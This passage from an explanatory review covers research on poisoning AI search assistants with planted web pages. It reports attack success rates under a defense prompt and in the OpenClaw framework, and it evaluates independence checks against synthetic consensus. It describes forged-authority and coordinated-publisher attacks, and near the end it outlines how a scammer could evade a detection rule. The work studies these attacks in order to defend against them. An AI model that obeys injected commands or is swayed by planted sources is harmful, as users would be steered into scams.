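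### Telling the model to be careful

The easiest defense to add is a warning in the model's instructions. Chen and colleagues tested one in SearchGEO, using a prompt based on guidance from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice. It told the model to examine its sources, check claims against other sources and look for injected commands. They also ran the models without this prompt in OpenClaw, an agent framework with its own instructions and tools.

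| Model | Attack success, standard setup | With the defense prompt | In OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The prompt reduced successful attacks on all three models, by about two thirds for MiniMax but only about a fifth for Gemini, the most vulnerable model.

OpenClaw helped two models and made Gemini slightly worse overall. In forged-authority attacks, where one planted page imitates a respected institution, OpenClaw raised Gemini's failure rate from 27.3% to about 59%. The researchers didn't find out which part of OpenClaw caused the increase. A company that changes the software around a model therefore can't assume that earlier safety results still apply.

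Li and colleagues found an even smaller benefit from a fixed warning about manipulated sources, which lowered the manipulation's average success rate from 50.3% to 47.0%. The warning lowered the rate more on GPT-5.5, but that model also made much less use of honest evidence. A warning worked far better in Wu and colleagues' tests, but every scam website in those tests showed some sign of fraud, which the models could usually recognize. A well-written false review may contain no such sign, so a warning may do little to help a model detect it.

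### Counting publishers instead of pages

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG count each page as a separate source. If one person wrote six of the ten pages, those six should count as one source, which would put the honest pages back in the majority. An independence check tries to identify pages with a common origin before the assistant compares their content. This would directly address synthetic consensus, because extra planted sources raised the attack success rate in SearchGEO only when they appeared to be distinct.

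The easiest step is to count copies as one source. Tang and colleagues traced a claim about a bicycle brand to two articles, one by an account in the Chinese promotion network and one on a car website. The articles shared a 2,630-character passage, and Baidu's assistant cited both in one answer. Software that compared their text could have counted them as one source. The same rule should apply to honest pages, because five news sites that reprint one press release provide only one account.

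Merging copies misses pages that one party wrote separately. Among the network's articles whose titles Tang and colleagues compared, only 14% had a nearly identical title on another account. A stronger check looks for accounts that work together. The researchers' rule accepts an account as part of the network if it has been active since the start of 2025 and shows at least one of these signs:

- It promotes several of the network's clients.
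- It shares a title with another account that promotes the same client.
- It posts about a client within a day of at least two other accounts that also promote that client.

To test the rule, one person read the complete article lists of a sample of Bilibili accounts and decided whether each account belonged to the network. Of the accounts the rule accepted, 92.3% belonged (its precision), and it found the same share of all the accounts that belonged (its recall). These figures come from only 72 accounts, and the margin of error for the precision runs from 83% to 97%.

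The sample also seems to contain very few ordinary accounts. The published percentages and margin fit a result in which the rule flagged 65 accounts as part of the network, 60 of them correctly, and missed five. That would leave seven ordinary accounts, of which the rule wrongly flagged five. If so, the test shows that the rule finds network accounts well, but not that it avoids flagging ordinary ones. Across its three platforms, the rule also flagged 51 genuine news outlets that carried sponsored articles. The researchers set these outlets aside.

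Both kinds of error would affect the vote. In the example with six planted pages and four honest ones, a check that linked all six planted pages would count them as one vote, and the real address would win by four to one. If the check linked only three of the six, the planted pages would still get four votes, and the result would be a tie. If it linked all six but also wrongly merged the four honest pages, the vote would be tied at one each.

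A scammer could make the links harder to find by opening a new account for every page, writing a fresh title each time and spreading the posts over several weeks. Each account would promote only one token, so none of the three signs would appear. This takes more work than copying one article, and some scams are too short-lived for weeks of preparation.

Tang and colleagues recommend that assistants treat coordinated pages as dependent evidence, and Chen and colleagues also call for independence checks. Neither team tested an assistant that uses such a check, so it is unknown how many bad answers one would prevent. Researchers could use SearchGEO's planted pages to test merging copied pages, but not to test a rule like Tang and colleagues', because the invented publishers have no posting history. To test such a rule, researchers would have to give those publishers posting histories and add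 honest publishers that sometimes cover the same product on the same day.

For a new token, an assistant that could perfectly tell which sources are independent would still not find an honest majority. It would only count the sellers' four pages as one source.
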